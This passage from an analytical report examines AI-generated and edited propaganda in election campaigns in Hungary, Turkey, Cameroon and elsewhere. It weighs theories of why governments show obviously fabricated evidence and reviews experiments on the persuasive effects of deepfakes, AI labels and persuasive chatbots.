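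Urbán now holds a similar view. Before the vote, the analyst Viktor Zsiday argued that economic data could predict election results and that propaganda had little influence on them. Urbán says his forecast of the Fidesz vote was fairly accurate. This is some evidence for the view, but one good forecast could be luck. If Zsiday derived his method from earlier elections, it would also already reflect the usual effect of Fidesz propaganda.

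Péter Krekó, the director of Political Capital, is more sceptical of economic explanations. He recalls that in 2022 more than half of voters believed an opposition government would send men to the front. Fidesz won that election, held a few weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, with much the same message but without the AI-generated war videos. By 2026 the war was four years old and Hungary had not joined it. The comparison suggests that the message had depended on its timing, and that more vivid pictures could not make up for the change. Krekó also blames a scandal over a presidential pardon for a man convicted of helping to cover up child abuse, which damaged a party that had campaigned on protecting children.

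A strong challenger probably mattered as much as any of this, because discontented voters needed someone to vote for. Smaller parties withdrew to avoid splitting the vote, and Magyar campaigned in rural areas that earlier opposition leaders had neglected. His conservative politics also made him harder to portray as a leftist. Direkt36's sources said Fidesz's digital team searched his speeches in 2024 for a remark about the war that it could twist, as it had done with his predecessor in 2022, but found none. That may be one reason the party's allies turned to fabricating statements by him.

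The evidence for fast debunking is weaker. Political Capital credits Magyar, journalists and researchers with warning voters about smears and Russian operations before they appeared, a form of prebunking. The idea is plausible, but nobody measured how many people heard the warnings or whether they judged later material differently. Magyar issued his denial about the telephone call after pro-government media had spread the clip widely.

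The clips may also have been poor propaganda. Urbán thinks Fidesz started using AI "too early and in too cheap a way", so that by the last weeks of the campaign even her 82-year-old mother had asked what AI was. She also argues that propaganda mobilised people who disliked it, especially the young. The party's leaders were slow to notice this. According to Direkt36's sources, the campaign team attributed Tisza's lead to Magyar's skill with Facebook and paid little attention to the discontent behind it, while friendly pollsters kept showing Fidesz ahead.

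### What one defeat can and cannot show

Fidesz lost the domestic list vote by 19.5 percentage points, so a two-point effect from the generated scenes, in either direction, would not have changed the outcome or been detectable in the national result. The scenes may have kept some loyal voters from leaving, since most Fidesz supporters still believed the war claim in late March. The fall in the perceived threat of war does not rule this out, because it might have fallen further without the campaign.

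Fülöp and Teczár call it "empirically unprovable" that disinformation succeeded or failed in deciding an election. That is right for a single national result, and controlled persuasion studies are better suited to measuring the effect of a clip. But the Hungarian campaign allows a more direct test, because someone aimed 93 advertisements for AI-generated war videos at five towns in one constituency. Researchers could compare the swing against Fidesz there with the swing in similar constituencies that received only the national advertisements. The comparison would be imperfect, because the advertiser did not choose the towns at random and a government minister was on the ballot there.

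## Why a government would show fabricated evidence

Viktor Orbán told his followers that the telephone call between Péter Magyar and Ursula von der Leyen was AI-generated, and he posted the video anyway. In 2023, President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan of Turkey showed a misleading video of his opponent to a huge rally, and two weeks later he told an interviewer that it did not matter whether the video was manipulated. Their behaviour suggests that fabricated evidence can be useful even when people don't believe it is real.

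Political scientists have several explanations for why governments use propaganda that many people see through. It may show the government's strength, force citizens to pretend to believe it, give supporters something to say, or leave opponents too unsure of one another to act. Most of this work predates generative video, so applying it to AI often requires some inference.

### Erdoğan's montage

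Turkey held a close presidential election on 14 May 2023. Cyprus Mail's *Doctored video fuels tensions in Turkey's close election race* (2023) reported that opinion polls put Kemal Kılıçdaroğlu, the leader of the Republican People's Party (CHP) and the candidate of a six-party alliance, ahead of Erdoğan. A week before the vote, Erdoğan addressed hundreds of thousands of people in Istanbul. He pointed to a large screen and asked whether they would vote for "these". The screen showed Kılıçdaroğlu inviting voters to go to the ballot box together, followed by Murat Karayılan, a founder of the Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK). Turkey, the United States and the European Union classify the PKK as a terrorist organisation. Turkish Minute reported that the clip lasted 14 seconds and went out on live television.

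Ünker and Sparrow (2023), in *Fact check*, a DW investigation, found that someone had cut together footage from two sources. Kılıçdaroğlu's words came from his own campaign advertisement, in which the next shot shows two women leaving a building. The footage of Karayılan probably came from a video, published by a Kurdish news agency in August 2021, of him discussing the start of the PKK's armed struggle.

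This was edited video, not AI-generated media. It joined two pieces of real footage, falsely suggesting that a PKK commander had appeared in Kılıçdaroğlu's campaign. Several Turkish outlets called it a deepfake, and the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *With traditional media in the tank for Erdogan* discusses it immediately after stating that the government used deepfake technology. The video made no claim about how officials would run the election or count the votes.

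On 22 May, between the two rounds of voting, a columnist close to the government asked Erdoğan about the video in an interview on the state broadcaster TRT. "Manipulated or not, these video recordings were made," he replied, according to Bianet's *Erdoğan acknowledges Kılıçdaroğlu-PKK video may be fabricated* (2023). The next day he told a rally that "a couple of witty youths" had made the video but that "the message is clear". His spokesman, İbrahim Kalın, argued that the elements in the video were real and that the only question was whether PKK figures had made such statements.

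Kalın was partly right. *Erdoğan slams continued PKK support for Kılıçdaroğlu* (2023), in the pro-government newspaper Daily Sabah, reports that several senior PKK members had openly supported Kılıçdaroğlu. But a candidate does not choose who endorses him, and the montage implied that Kılıçdaroğlu had worked with them.

An Ankara judge blocked a Twitter post containing the video because it attacked Kılıçdaroğlu's personal rights, according to Bianet's *Judge orders block on misleading video linking Kılıçdaroğlu to PKK*. The opposition also filed a criminal complaint. Erdoğan had led the first round by 49.52% to 44.88% (Duvar English, *CHP files criminal complaint against Erdoğan over montage video*, 2023), and he won the run-off on 28 May.

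The election result cannot show whether the montage video helped Erdoğan. DFRLab's *A snapshot of Turkey’s information environment prior to the presidential election* (2023) found that the claim that terrorists supported the opposition was the dominant narrative of the first round, so voters heard the accusation many times without the video.

### Persuasion

The simplest explanation is that rulers fabricate evidence to change people's minds. Guriev and Treisman (2019) argue in *Informational Autocrats* that many modern autocrats survive by convincing the public that they are competent, and rely much less on terror than their predecessors. In their model, a small, informed elite knows whether the ruler is competent. Everyone else judges from living standards, state propaganda and whatever the elite manages to tell them. If the public decides that the ruler is incompetent, it overthrows him.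 He can spend money on propaganda, censorship or buying the elite's silence, but this leaves less for raising living standards.

Guriev and Treisman acknowledge that such manipulation works only if the public does not detect it. They therefore expected educated people, who are more likely to detect it, to be more critical than everyone else. Gallup World Poll data from 2006 to 2017 fit this prediction. In authoritarian states, people with a university education approved of their leaders less than other citizens did. They were also less likely to believe that the media were free, by up to 8 percentage points in the most censored countries. This gap disappeared in countries where the press was free. Education is only a rough measure of political knowledge, but the pattern is consistent with censorship misleading part of the public.

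This explanation fits the cases in which someone hid who was speaking, such as the House of News presenters, the Rwandan accounts and the "World News" anchor in Bangladesh, all of which lost their value once people knew what they were. It also fits the Turkish montage on the day of the rally, when few people in the crowd could have compared it with the original advertisement.

This explanation fits Erdoğan's later remarks less well. A ruler who depended on undetected manipulation should have denied it or changed the subject. Instead, six days before the run-off, Erdoğan kept making the accusation but no longer defended the video.

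Guriev and Treisman also expected informational autocrats to sound like capable managers. In the speeches they analysed, violence-related words made up 0.51% of these leaders' vocabulary, compared with 1.41% for overt dictators. They count Orbán's Hungary among the informational autocracies, though they did not analyse his speeches. Yet Fidesz showed voters a soldier's execution. Their article suggests a possible reason. A ruler can't easily hide a downturn from people whose wages are falling, and the Kremlin has responded to bad economic news by blaming foreign enemies. Growth in Hungary had stalled by 2026, so Fidesz had few achievements to advertise and more reason to warn about Brussels and the war.

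A government can also change its methods. Russia was one of the original examples of an informational autocracy, but it increased both propaganda and repression after invading Ukraine in 2022 (Gitmez and Sonin, *Propaganda and Repression*, 2024).

### Persuading without deceiving

Propaganda can persuade people even if they know that the picture is invented. *Generative Propaganda* (Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 72 people in Taiwan and India around the 2024 elections. The 35 in Taiwan worked against online manipulation as fact-checkers, journalists, researchers or officials. The 37 in India also included consultants, influencers and advertisers who made political content, so the direct evidence about creators' motives comes only from India.

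The researchers sorted AI-generated portrayals of politicians by whether the use of AI was obvious and whether the portrayal was flattering.

| | AI use is obvious | AI use is hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Flattering | "Soft fake": a candidate's cloned voice sings a song | "Auth fake": a candidate has his speech dubbed into other languages |
| Hostile | "Deep roast": opposition leaders' faces appear in a Bollywood scene | "Deepfake": someone alters a speech to add controversial statements |

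This definition of a deepfake is narrower than the usual one. Orbán's version of the telephone call shows real people saying things they never said, but he disclosed that it was made with AI, so under this definition it would be closer to a deep roast.

Hidden, hostile fakes were rarer than the interviewees had expected. Creators in India mostly wanted people to see a politician in a particular way, and they could do that openly. Ritwick Shrivastav, a political consultant, deliberately made a picture of a candidate cartoonish. He said people who understood the narrative "do not care whether the image is real". Erdoğan made almost the same argument when he said the message of the montage was clear.

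The creators also had practical reasons to be open. One influencer became more careful about facts after an arrest. Divyendra Singh Jadoun, who runs an AI company, began adding a visible watermark after a deepfake of a Bollywood actress caused a national scandal. Balram Vishwakarma, a social media marketer, said he would lose work if people in his small industry found out he was doing something shady.

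The interviewees in Taiwan worried more about volume than about any single lie. They described networks that used AI to write many versions of the same message, so that the message crowded out other subjects and looked like public opinion. Audrey Tang, then Taiwan's digital minister, compared this to a denial-of-service attack, in which someone overwhelms a website with requests. The Rwandan network did much the same when it filled #RwandaClassified with its own posts.

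The creators would have less reason to be open in a state where the government controls the courts. An Indian influencer labels his work because a judge might punish him and clients might leave. A ruling party with influence over prosecutors has less to fear, and a contractor who works mainly for that party may win business by deceiving the public. In Tanzania the authorities threatened people who shared genuine footage. Daepp and colleagues found that the risk of punishment or lost clients did little to restrain anonymous accounts, which is probably true everywhere.

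India is an imperfect contrast with the authoritarian cases, because the V-Dem Institute has classed it as an electoral autocracy for several years. Whether a creator has official protection may matter more than how researchers classify the country. People who agree to an interview also have a reason to present their work as honest, so the study may understate how much deception occurs.

### Signalling strength

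A government may not care whether anyone believes its propaganda, as long as people can see how much power it took to produce. The French historian Paul Veyne applied this idea to Trajan's Column in Rome, whose 184 carved scenes of conquest are mostly too high to make out from the ground. *Propaganda as Signaling* (2015), an Abandoned Footnotes blog post about Veyne and more recent research, explains his view that the column's size and excess expressed the emperor's power, whether or not anyone could follow the story.

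In *Why Governments and Parties Manipulate Elections*, Simpser (2013) used similar reasoning to explain why some governments cheat in elections they would win anyway. Blatant, excessive fraud makes the ruler look strong, which affects how citizens, officials and rivals behave afterwards. As Reuter and Szakonyi (2021) summarise the argument, fraud can signal to challengers that resistance is futile.

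Huang applied signalling to propaganda in *Propaganda as Signaling* (2015), which gave the blog post its title. He studied students at a Chinese university who had to take political education courses that most of them disliked. Those who remembered more of the content were no more satisfied with the government, but they were less willing to take part in dissent. The blog's author broadly accepts the theory but doubts that the study shows what caused this effect. Able students might judge the government's strength more accurately, although Huang accounted for academic standing.

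A signal of strength is informative only if imitating it would cost a weak government more than it would gain. Suppose looking strong is worth 10 to any government, and a government can look strong by filling a stadium. A strong government has loyal officials and willing supporters, so filling the stadium costs it 4. A weak one would have to bribe or threaten almost everyone who came, at a cost of 15. The strong government gains 6 and the weak one would lose 5, so only the strong one fills the stadium. Anyone who sees the crowd can then infer that the government is strong, even if the slogans on the banners are nonsense.

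If AI generation cuts the costs to 1 and 2, the weak government would gain 8 by making a display that viewers still took as proof of strength. Both governments would therefore make one, and viewers would learn nothing from it. Someone who thought there was a 50% chance that the government was strong would still think so after watching.

Both governments may then have to make the display even though viewers learn nothing from it. If it leaves viewers at 50%, it is worth about 5 instead of 10, which is still more than it costs. Both will keep making displays if viewers would take silence as a sign of weakness, but neither has a reason to if viewers draw no conclusion from a display or from silence.

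Economists have studied this problem in other settings. *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (2026) presents a formal model of people who demonstrate their ability through the quality of their work. In the model, AI assistance makes imitation easier and, under certain conditions, leads able and less able people to produce work of the same quality. *Making Talk Cheap* (2025) simulates an online labour market in which workers can write tailored proposals without effort. Employers no longer learn anything from the proposals and have to judge workers by their other observable characteristics. Neither paper deals with governments, so applying their reasoning to propaganda is an inference.

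Cameroon's election is consistent with that inference. Viewers learned little about Paul Biya's support from his AI-generated crowds, but they could compare his small real rally with Issa Tchiroma Bakary's much larger one. Real crowds were better evidence of support because they were harder for Biya to produce than generated ones.

### The cost of making others repeat it

Defenders of the signalling theory can reasonably reply that propaganda may be harder to spread than to make. *The Pathology of Hard Propaganda* (Huang, 2018) attributes the signal to the state's capacity to "impose such unpersuasive messages on society". Many Chinese people dislike or ridicule the main state television news, but the government can still broadcast it to the whole country at seven every evening, and cheaper video production would not change that power.

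Suppose a government also has to make broadcasters, officials and celebrities endorse an obvious falsehood. This costs a strong government 3, because these people already obey it, and a weak one 12, because many would refuse or leak the instructions. Adding these costs to those of AI generation restores the difference in cost between strong and weak governments.

| Display | Strong government's cost and net gain | Weak government's cost and net gain | Who makes it |
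|---|---|---|---|
| Real crowd | 4, gain of 6 | 15, loss of 5 | Only the strong one |
| Generated crowd | 1, gain of 9 | 2, gain of 8 | Both |
| Generated crowd that others must endorse | 4, gain of 6 | 14, loss of 4 | Only the strong one |

The net gains depend on viewers taking the display as proof of strength, and they would have no reason to do so in the case shown in the second row. Applying Huang's argument to AI this way is also an inference.

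If a government shows fabricated evidence to demonstrate that it can make people repeat it, an obvious fake could be a better signal than a convincing one, because a broadcaster who repeats something plausible may simply believe it. But the documented cases contain little evidence that anyone was forced to endorse a generated clip. State television in Venezuela and Hungary broadcast such material, but both governments already controlled those channels, so viewers learned little new. The Nigerian who made one of the R. Kelly videos about Ibrahim Traoré said he did it out of admiration and for money, so his video is not evidence of Traoré's power to compel people.

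Hidden authorship is an even bigger problem for the signalling theory. A government cannot show its strength through a video that people think came from someone else, so the theory cannot explain House of News or the Rwandan network before they were exposed.

The evidence for the theory is also indirect. In Huang's 2018 experiment, crude propaganda worsened Chinese participants' opinion of the state and made them less willing to protest, a combination that persuasion alone would not produce. But the reported results include no direct measure of how strong participants thought the state was, so fear or caution could have affected their answers in some other way.

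Blatant cheating can also anger voters. *Candidate Filtering* (Szakonyi 2020) reports survey experiments in Russia in which voters reacted less negatively to the rejection of candidates than to ballot stuffing. This gives a ruler a reason to prefer quieter methods. A supporter of the signalling theory could answer that only a strong ruler can withstand the anger. That may be true, but if both approval and anger count as evidence of success, no public reaction could count against the theory. To test it, researchers would need to measure perceived strength separately.

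If Erdoğan's answer on TRT was a signal of strength, that was at most a by-product. He was fighting for votes in a race that had just gone to a second round, and he had first shown the clip as if it were genuine. The answer might still have been a signal of this kind, since he came close to admitting the manipulation on the state's own channel and carried on.

### Making everyone pretend

In *Ambiguities of Domination*, the political scientist Wedeen (2015) asks why Syria spent scarce resources on a personality cult that most Syrians did not believe. Official rhetoric praised President Hafiz al-Asad as the "gallant knight" and the country's "premier pharmacist". Wedeen argues that the cult worked because people had to act as if they revered him. A review in the Middle East Quarterly quotes her conclusion that the regime could "compel people to say the ridiculous and to avow the absurd".

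Wedeen's article *Acting “As If”* (1998) begins with a story about a soldier she calls M, which she heard from a friend of his. An officer ordered M and other soldiers to recount their dreams. One said he had seen the leader's image in the sky and climbed ladders of fire to kiss it, and others described similar visions. Then M said he had dreamed that his mother was a prostitute in the officer's bedroom. He was beaten and discharged.

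Nobody in the story had to believe in the dreams. Each soldier who played along became complicit and showed the others that he would obey, which made it harder for the next man to refuse. Soldiers who privately found the performance absurd could not tell how many others agreed.

Enforced pretence differs from signalling because ordinary people have to take part. A parade that 10,000 people must attend makes all of them complicit, but a generated parade involves only the people who make it and those who have to praise it. This suggests that a government seeking enforced pretence would lose most of the benefit by replacing real participants with artificial ones.

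The closest case is Rwanda, where a former journalist says the authorities encourage young people to open social media accounts and defend Paul Kagame. People who write the praise themselves are participating, but one person using ChatGPT can write posts for many accounts, so the number of posts no longer indicates how many people took part.

In other countries, people refused to pretend they believed the fabrications. Cameroonians mocked Biya's video, Magyar condemned Fidesz's execution clip, and Kılıçdaroğlu publicly called Erdoğan a fraud. Even Kalın did not have to insist that the montage was genuine, since he could defend the accusation with real PKK statements. Burkina Faso's government punishes critics severely, but much of the audience for the Traoré clips was abroad, where the government could not make anyone applaud.

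### Something for supporters to say

Fabricated evidence can also help a ruler motivate the officials, police officers and party workers he depends on, who may be less willing to act for him if they expect him to fall. *Electoral Manipulation as Bureaucratic Control* (Gehlbach and Simpser, 2015) presents a formal model in which electoral manipulation can convince a bureaucrat that the ruler is secure, so the bureaucrat does work he would otherwise avoid.

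Their model concerns confidence in the ruler's survival, but supporters may also need a justification, which the model doesn't include. A party worker who has to defend the government to his neighbours can use an accusation that fits in one sentence, ideally with pictures. It can help him even if he doubts some of the details and his neighbours don't change their minds.

Turkey is the best example. After journalists exposed the montage, Erdoğan and Kalın began to argue that the editing did not matter because PKK figures really had supported Kılıçdaroğlu. Daily Sabah reported that the footage was heavily edited, but its article still opened with the claim that PKK leaders were seeking votes for him. Erdoğan's supporters could therefore accept that the video was edited and still believe the accusation.

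Orbán's chief of staff similarly defended the execution clip by saying it showed "the reality of the war". In Tanzania, many of the accounts that attacked CNN repeated the government spokesman's vocabulary.

This explanation is easy to apply after the event, because loyal supporters repeat most of what a leader says. It also does not explain why supporters need a fabricated video when a slogan might be enough. Better evidence would be leaked instructions to party workers, or a study of whether supporters made an accusation more often after a clip appeared.

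### Confusion and collective action

People who know their government is lying may still fail to act together. In *Propaganda and Credulity*, the political scientist Andrew Little discusses why governments lie to people who expect it. Besides signalling, he mentions that manipulation may leave citizens less informed and therefore less likely to take risky action against the government.

A citizen deciding whether to protest needs to know what others will do as well as whether the election was stolen. Suppose she values a successful protest at 10 and would lose 15 by joining one that failed. If p is her estimate of the chance of success, she gains on average

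10p − 15(1 − p)

and should join only if p is above 0.6. When everyone has seen the same convincing video of ballot stuffing, she might put p at 0.8 and expect to gain 5. If officials then say that the video is fake, she may remain certain that it is real but suspect that many of her neighbours have doubts. If that lowers p to 0.5, she expects to lose 2.5 and stays at home. Her own opinion of the election has not changed.

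Huang and Cruz's results in *Propaganda, Presumed Influence, and Collective Protest* (2022) suggest that propaganda can control dissent more effectively by leading people to think it has influenced others than by influencing them directly. A clumsy fake may therefore be useful to a government if sophisticated viewers assume that less sophisticated ones believe it.

AI researchers anticipated something similar before convincing video generators existed. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2018 report, suggested that authoritarian governments might benefit if people came to care less about objective truth and accepted whatever the authorities said.

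The confusion theory fits the Russian warnings about fake footage, which made it easier to dismiss real footage as fake (the liar's dividend), and the Tanzanian health ministry's denial of the morgue video. It also fits the flooding of #RwandaClassified, since people cannot rally around an investigation they cannot find. It doesn't fit campaign material meant to win votes. Fidesz needed Hungarians to be sure that Magyar was dangerous, and Erdoğan needed Turks to be sure that Kılıçdaroğlu had the PKK's support. There is also no obvious reason why a song praising Traoré would make protest harder to organise.

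Confusion also harms the government that creates it. Ella Pamfilova, Russia's chief election official, warned that intruders could falsify video streams from polling stations, then switched on a video wall showing those streams. If viewers took her warning seriously, they had less reason to trust the footage on the wall. A government that teaches people to doubt all video cannot easily use video of its own crowds to show that it is popular.

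### When a clip is almost free

These theories assume that a government has a reason for what it publishes. That assumption was safer when propaganda was expensive, because a party that hired actors, uniforms and a film crew to stage an execution must have expected a substantial benefit. Now that a party can generate the same scene in an afternoon, it may do so only to see what happens.

Some crude propaganda may have no strategy behind it. Huang suggests that lower-level officials sometimes produce heavy-handed material out of habit and because it is easier to make than something subtle. AI makes it easier still. A theory of government strategy also explains little about creators with private motives, such as the advertising income that some people earned from the Traoré videos.

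The money spent on distributing a clip is now better evidence of intent than the clip itself. In Hungary, the pro-Fidesz group NEM's heavy advertising and the war videos aimed at a single constituency show that the advertisers badly wanted voters to see this material. No comparable spending has come to light for most of the Traoré clips.

| Explanation | Cases it fits best | What it fails to explain |
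|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | House of News in Venezuela, Rwanda's network, the invented news anchor in Bangladesh, Fidesz's war clips | Erdoğan's indifference after journalists exposed the montage; Biya's use of crowds that many viewers recognised as generated |
| Signalling strength | None clearly; possibly Erdoğan's refusal to back down | Cheap clips that a weak government could also make; campaigns that hid their sponsor |
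| Enforced public pretence | None fully; official encouragement to praise Kagame online comes closest | Open mockery in Cameroon and Hungary; generated crowds that require nobody to take part |
| A story for supporters and officials | Turkey's montage, Fidesz's war clips | Why a slogan would not be enough; material aimed mainly at foreigners |
| Confusion that discourages collective action | Russia's warnings, Tanzania's denials, the flooding of #RwandaClassified | Flattering videos of Biya and Traoré; accusations meant to win votes |
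| Low cost, profit or enthusiasm | Many of the Traoré clips | Heavy advertising in Hungary; Erdoğan's personal use of the montage |

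## What experiments show about the effect on opinion

Experiments have found that a deepfake can hurt viewers' opinion of the person it shows even when they know it is fake. They have also found that a long conversation with an AI system can change people's views on policy more than a conversation with a champion debater. Effects in everyday use are much smaller. Most of these studies took place in democracies, and none tested AI-generated video from an authoritarian election campaign on the voters it targeted.

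### Deepfakes with and without a warning

*The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026) tested whether a warning cancels the influence of a deepfake. In one of its three experiments, 275 Americans read about an invented local official and watched a one-minute video of him. Some saw an actor playing the official admit to taking a bribe. Others saw a deepfake of the same scene with a different face. A control group saw a version in which the noise of a slot machine drowned out the confession. Participants then rated the official's guilt from −3 (definitely not guilty) to +3 (definitely guilty).

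| Warning before the video | Average guilt rating, deepfake | Average guilt rating, real video |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.14 | 2.18 |
| "Deepfake videos exist" | 0.73 | 1.49 |
| "This video is a deepfake" | 0.62 | 1.29 |

The control group's average rating was −0.29. The deepfake raised the average by 2.43 points without a warning and by 0.91 points with a specific one, so more than a third of the effect remained despite the specific warning. In another of the experiments, even people who accepted that the video was fake gave an average rating of 0.87, compared with −0.40 in the control group.

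The ratings for the real video are relevant to Russia's warnings about fake footage. A general reminder that deepfakes exist made the genuine confession less damaging, although participants were not significantly more likely to call the video fake. Falsely telling participants that the real video was a deepfake did make them more suspicious of it. However, each group had only 34 to 48 people, and a false label on a real video had no significant effect in a later experiment with 223 British participants.

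A more serious limitation is that the official was fictional. Participants knew almost nothing else about him and may have accepted the confession as a given in the story. Voters usually know more about a real politician and already like or dislike him.

Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026), in *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, found a similar pattern with 1,250 British participants. They used Synthesia, the software behind Venezuela's House of News presenters, to create a witness who accused a fictional politician of a hit-and-run. A warning reduced the video's influence, but warned participants still thought the politician guiltier than people who had only read about the crash. Participants trusted the witness more when she had an Indian accent than when she had a British one, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. This may be because flaws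 in an artificial voice are harder to hear in an unfamiliar accent. If so, the House of News presenters' American accents may have helped to hide that they were artificial.

Deepfake video is sometimes no more persuasive than older kinds of fabrication. WashU's *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds* describes two experiments with 5,724 Americans in 2020. Deepfakes turned viewers against the targeted politician about as much as other fake news or negative campaign advertisements did. The technology has improved greatly since then, and quality seems to matter. PsyPost's *Homemade political deepfakes can fool voters* describes a study of invented stories about Irish politicians. In that study, 6% of participants falsely remembered the event after reading about it, compared with 14% after an audio or video deepfake and 25% after one made with a paid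 service.

The effect on voting intentions was less consistent. The better deepfake of Simon Harris reduced participants' desire to vote for him by 23%, and an audio-only version reduced it by 31%. Deepfakes of Mary Lou McDonald had no effect. An accusation's content and target may therefore matter more than whether it comes with pictures.

### What a label changes

A warning that a video is fake tells viewers that the event did not happen, whereas an "AI-generated" label only tells them how the material was made. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), 1,601 Americans read AI-written arguments about public policy. Some saw a label attributing the text to an AI model, others saw one attributing it to a human expert, and the rest saw no label. Almost everyone who saw a label believed it, but the labels had no significant effect on attitudes,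 judgements of accuracy or willingness to share the text.

*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found a similar result for conversations with chatbots. Support for a policy rose by 12.6 points out of 100 among people who talked to an unlabelled chatbot and by 13.1 points among those who saw an AI label. Nearly everyone who saw the label remembered it. Telling people that the chatbot was trying to persuade them did reduce its influence.

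By contrast, *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2025) found that labels made people think content was less accurate, though the wider effects were limited. The results may differ because people can judge an argument on its merits whoever wrote it, while a supposed record of an event is worth much less if the event never happened. Viktor Orbán's labelled telephone call was partly an argument that Péter Magyar would obey Brussels, so these experiments give little reason to think the label weakened it much.

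### A propaganda site that switched to AI

The website DC Weekly posed as an American news outlet but belonged to a Russian influence operation. It helped spread a false story, repeated by some members of the US Congress, that Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had bought luxury yachts. Until September 2023 it copied most of its articles almost word for word from sites such as The Gateway Pundit and RT. On 20 September it began using an OpenAI model to rewrite stories, mainly from Fox News and Russian state media. The operators left some of the model's notes in the published text, including a note that the article took a critical tone towards US support for Ukraine.

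Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025), in *Generative propaganda*, used this change to study AI in a working propaganda campaign. They collected 22,889 articles from April to November 2023 and found that daily output rose to 2.4 times its earlier level. The site had slowed in the two months before the switch, so they compared output with the busier period before that. They could not rule out the effects of other changes at the site, such as new staff or more money.

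The content also changed. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average score for mentioning guns rose from 0.29 to 0.69 and the score for crime from 0.61 to 0.83. The researchers also measured the mix of topics with entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of an article devoted to topic i. An article about a single topic scores 0, and one that covers many topics equally scores highest. The average rose from 0.29 to 0.45. Because this is an average of scores for individual articles, it shows that each article mixed more topics, not necessarily that the site as a whole covered more subjects. The wider choice of sources is better evidence that it did.

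The researchers showed 880 Americans articles about the war in Ukraine, drawn from ten published before the site's switch to AI and ten published after it. Both sets substantially increased agreement with the articles' main claims. The older articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was not statistically significant, and participants found the site equally credible in both periods. AI therefore let the operators publish far more without an obvious loss of quality. Because the researchers chose what participants read, the survey does not show how many people read the site or whether the extra articles changed more minds.

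### AI against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the three that measured attitudes, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a person or an AI system, and rated the proposal again. The control group had a non-political chat. Some of the human persuaders could win up to £1,000, and the debaters among them had hours of paid preparation.

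| Persuader | Shift in opinion, compared with the control group |
|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI | About 13 points |

The AI systems seem to have won by supplying more information. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited them to human writing speed and length, that fell to about 12, and their advantage over the coached debaters disappeared. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. Participants were also poor at noticing falsehoods, since the share of inaccurate claims was almost unrelated to whether they thought their partner had lied.

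Among people whom the researchers surveyed again five to ten months later, the effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. A conversation just before an election could therefore matter much more than the same conversation a year earlier.

### Eight weeks of covert argument

Participants in those experiments had agreed to discuss a particular subject. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. They recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use a chatbot they had built. After four weeks, they randomly assigned 3,160 participants to different versions. One version secretly argued against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. Other participants used an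 ordinary chatbot for eight weeks, and some of them then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely opinions vary). The open conversation moved it by 0.36, about ten times as much. Support for a payment of $1,500 a month shifted by 1 percentage point after the covert argument and 21 points after the open conversation. The 95% confidence interval for the smaller shift ran from −1.6 to 3.7, so the true effect on that question could have been zero.

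The covert chatbot had few chances to argue. It mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the participants assigned to it never saw a mention. That was despite the researchers' adding economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. But low exposure explains only part of the result. The average effect is roughly

average effect = share of people reached × effect on those reached

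Assignment to the covert version increased the share of people who received an argument by 51 percentage points, and the estimated effect on those people was 0.068. Multiplying the two gives the overall result of about 0.034. If each of them had moved by 0.36 instead, the average would have been 0.18. Limited reach therefore cut the effect roughly in half, and the weaker effect of a passing mention cut it by a further factor of five. Some of that difference may be due to timing, because participants answered questions immediately after the open conversation but often days or weeks after a covert mention.

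The covert version also irritated people. They rated it as more biased than the ordinary chatbot and were less willing to recommend it.

### From conversations to clips

The 21-point shift is a poor guide to what a short propaganda video can do. Unlike a video, a chatbot can answer a person's objections and keep supplying new claims. The conversations that Hackenburg and colleagues studied lasted a median of 14 minutes, while Fidesz's video of a soldier's execution lasted 33 seconds. Participants were also paid for their attention, whereas someone scrolling on a phone can leave after two seconds.

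Clips could still do harm even though the covert chatbot had only a small effect. A video can show a frightening scene more vividly than text can, and it can repeat an accusation many times. A government that controls television can also show a clip to millions of people without waiting for them to raise the subject. This exposure is the biggest difference between a state broadcast and the chatbot experiment, in which low exposure did much to limit the effect.

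Deepfakes may reach very few people when nobody controls the channel. *Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election* (Livernoche, Musulan and colleagues, 2025) examined 187,778 posts on X, Bluesky and Reddit. Its detector classed 5.9% of election-related images as deepfakes, but most were harmless or non-political, and harmful ones accounted for only 0.1% of views on X. If a clip shifts opinion among its viewers by two percentage points and reaches one voter in ten, it shifts opinion across the electorate by 0.2 points. If state television showed the same clip to 80% of voters and they found it equally persuasive, the shift would be 1.6 points.

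### Experiments in China

The most useful evidence on audiences under authoritarian rule comes from China, though it concerns text and photographs rather than generated video. In April 2016 Huang showed 598 internet users either no propaganda or one of three real examples: a gushing poem to Xi Jinping with a photograph, an attack on an outspoken businessman, or a report that 95% of overseas viewers had enjoyed a state television gala. Propaganda lowered participants' opinion of China's overall situation by 0.045 and their willingness to protest by 0.069, both on scales from 0 to 1, and increased their interest in moving abroad. The gala report, the blandest of the three, had no significant effect on attitudes.

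This mix of lower approval and less willingness to protest fits the signalling theory. *Does Hard Propaganda (Also) Work in Democracies?* measured perceived strength directly, by studying American reactions to Trump administration images during the 2020 protests. It found that crude propaganda could convey more strength than ordinary political messages to both supporters and opponents. But it also stirred up opposition among Trump's opponents, who had much less to fear from protesting than people in China.

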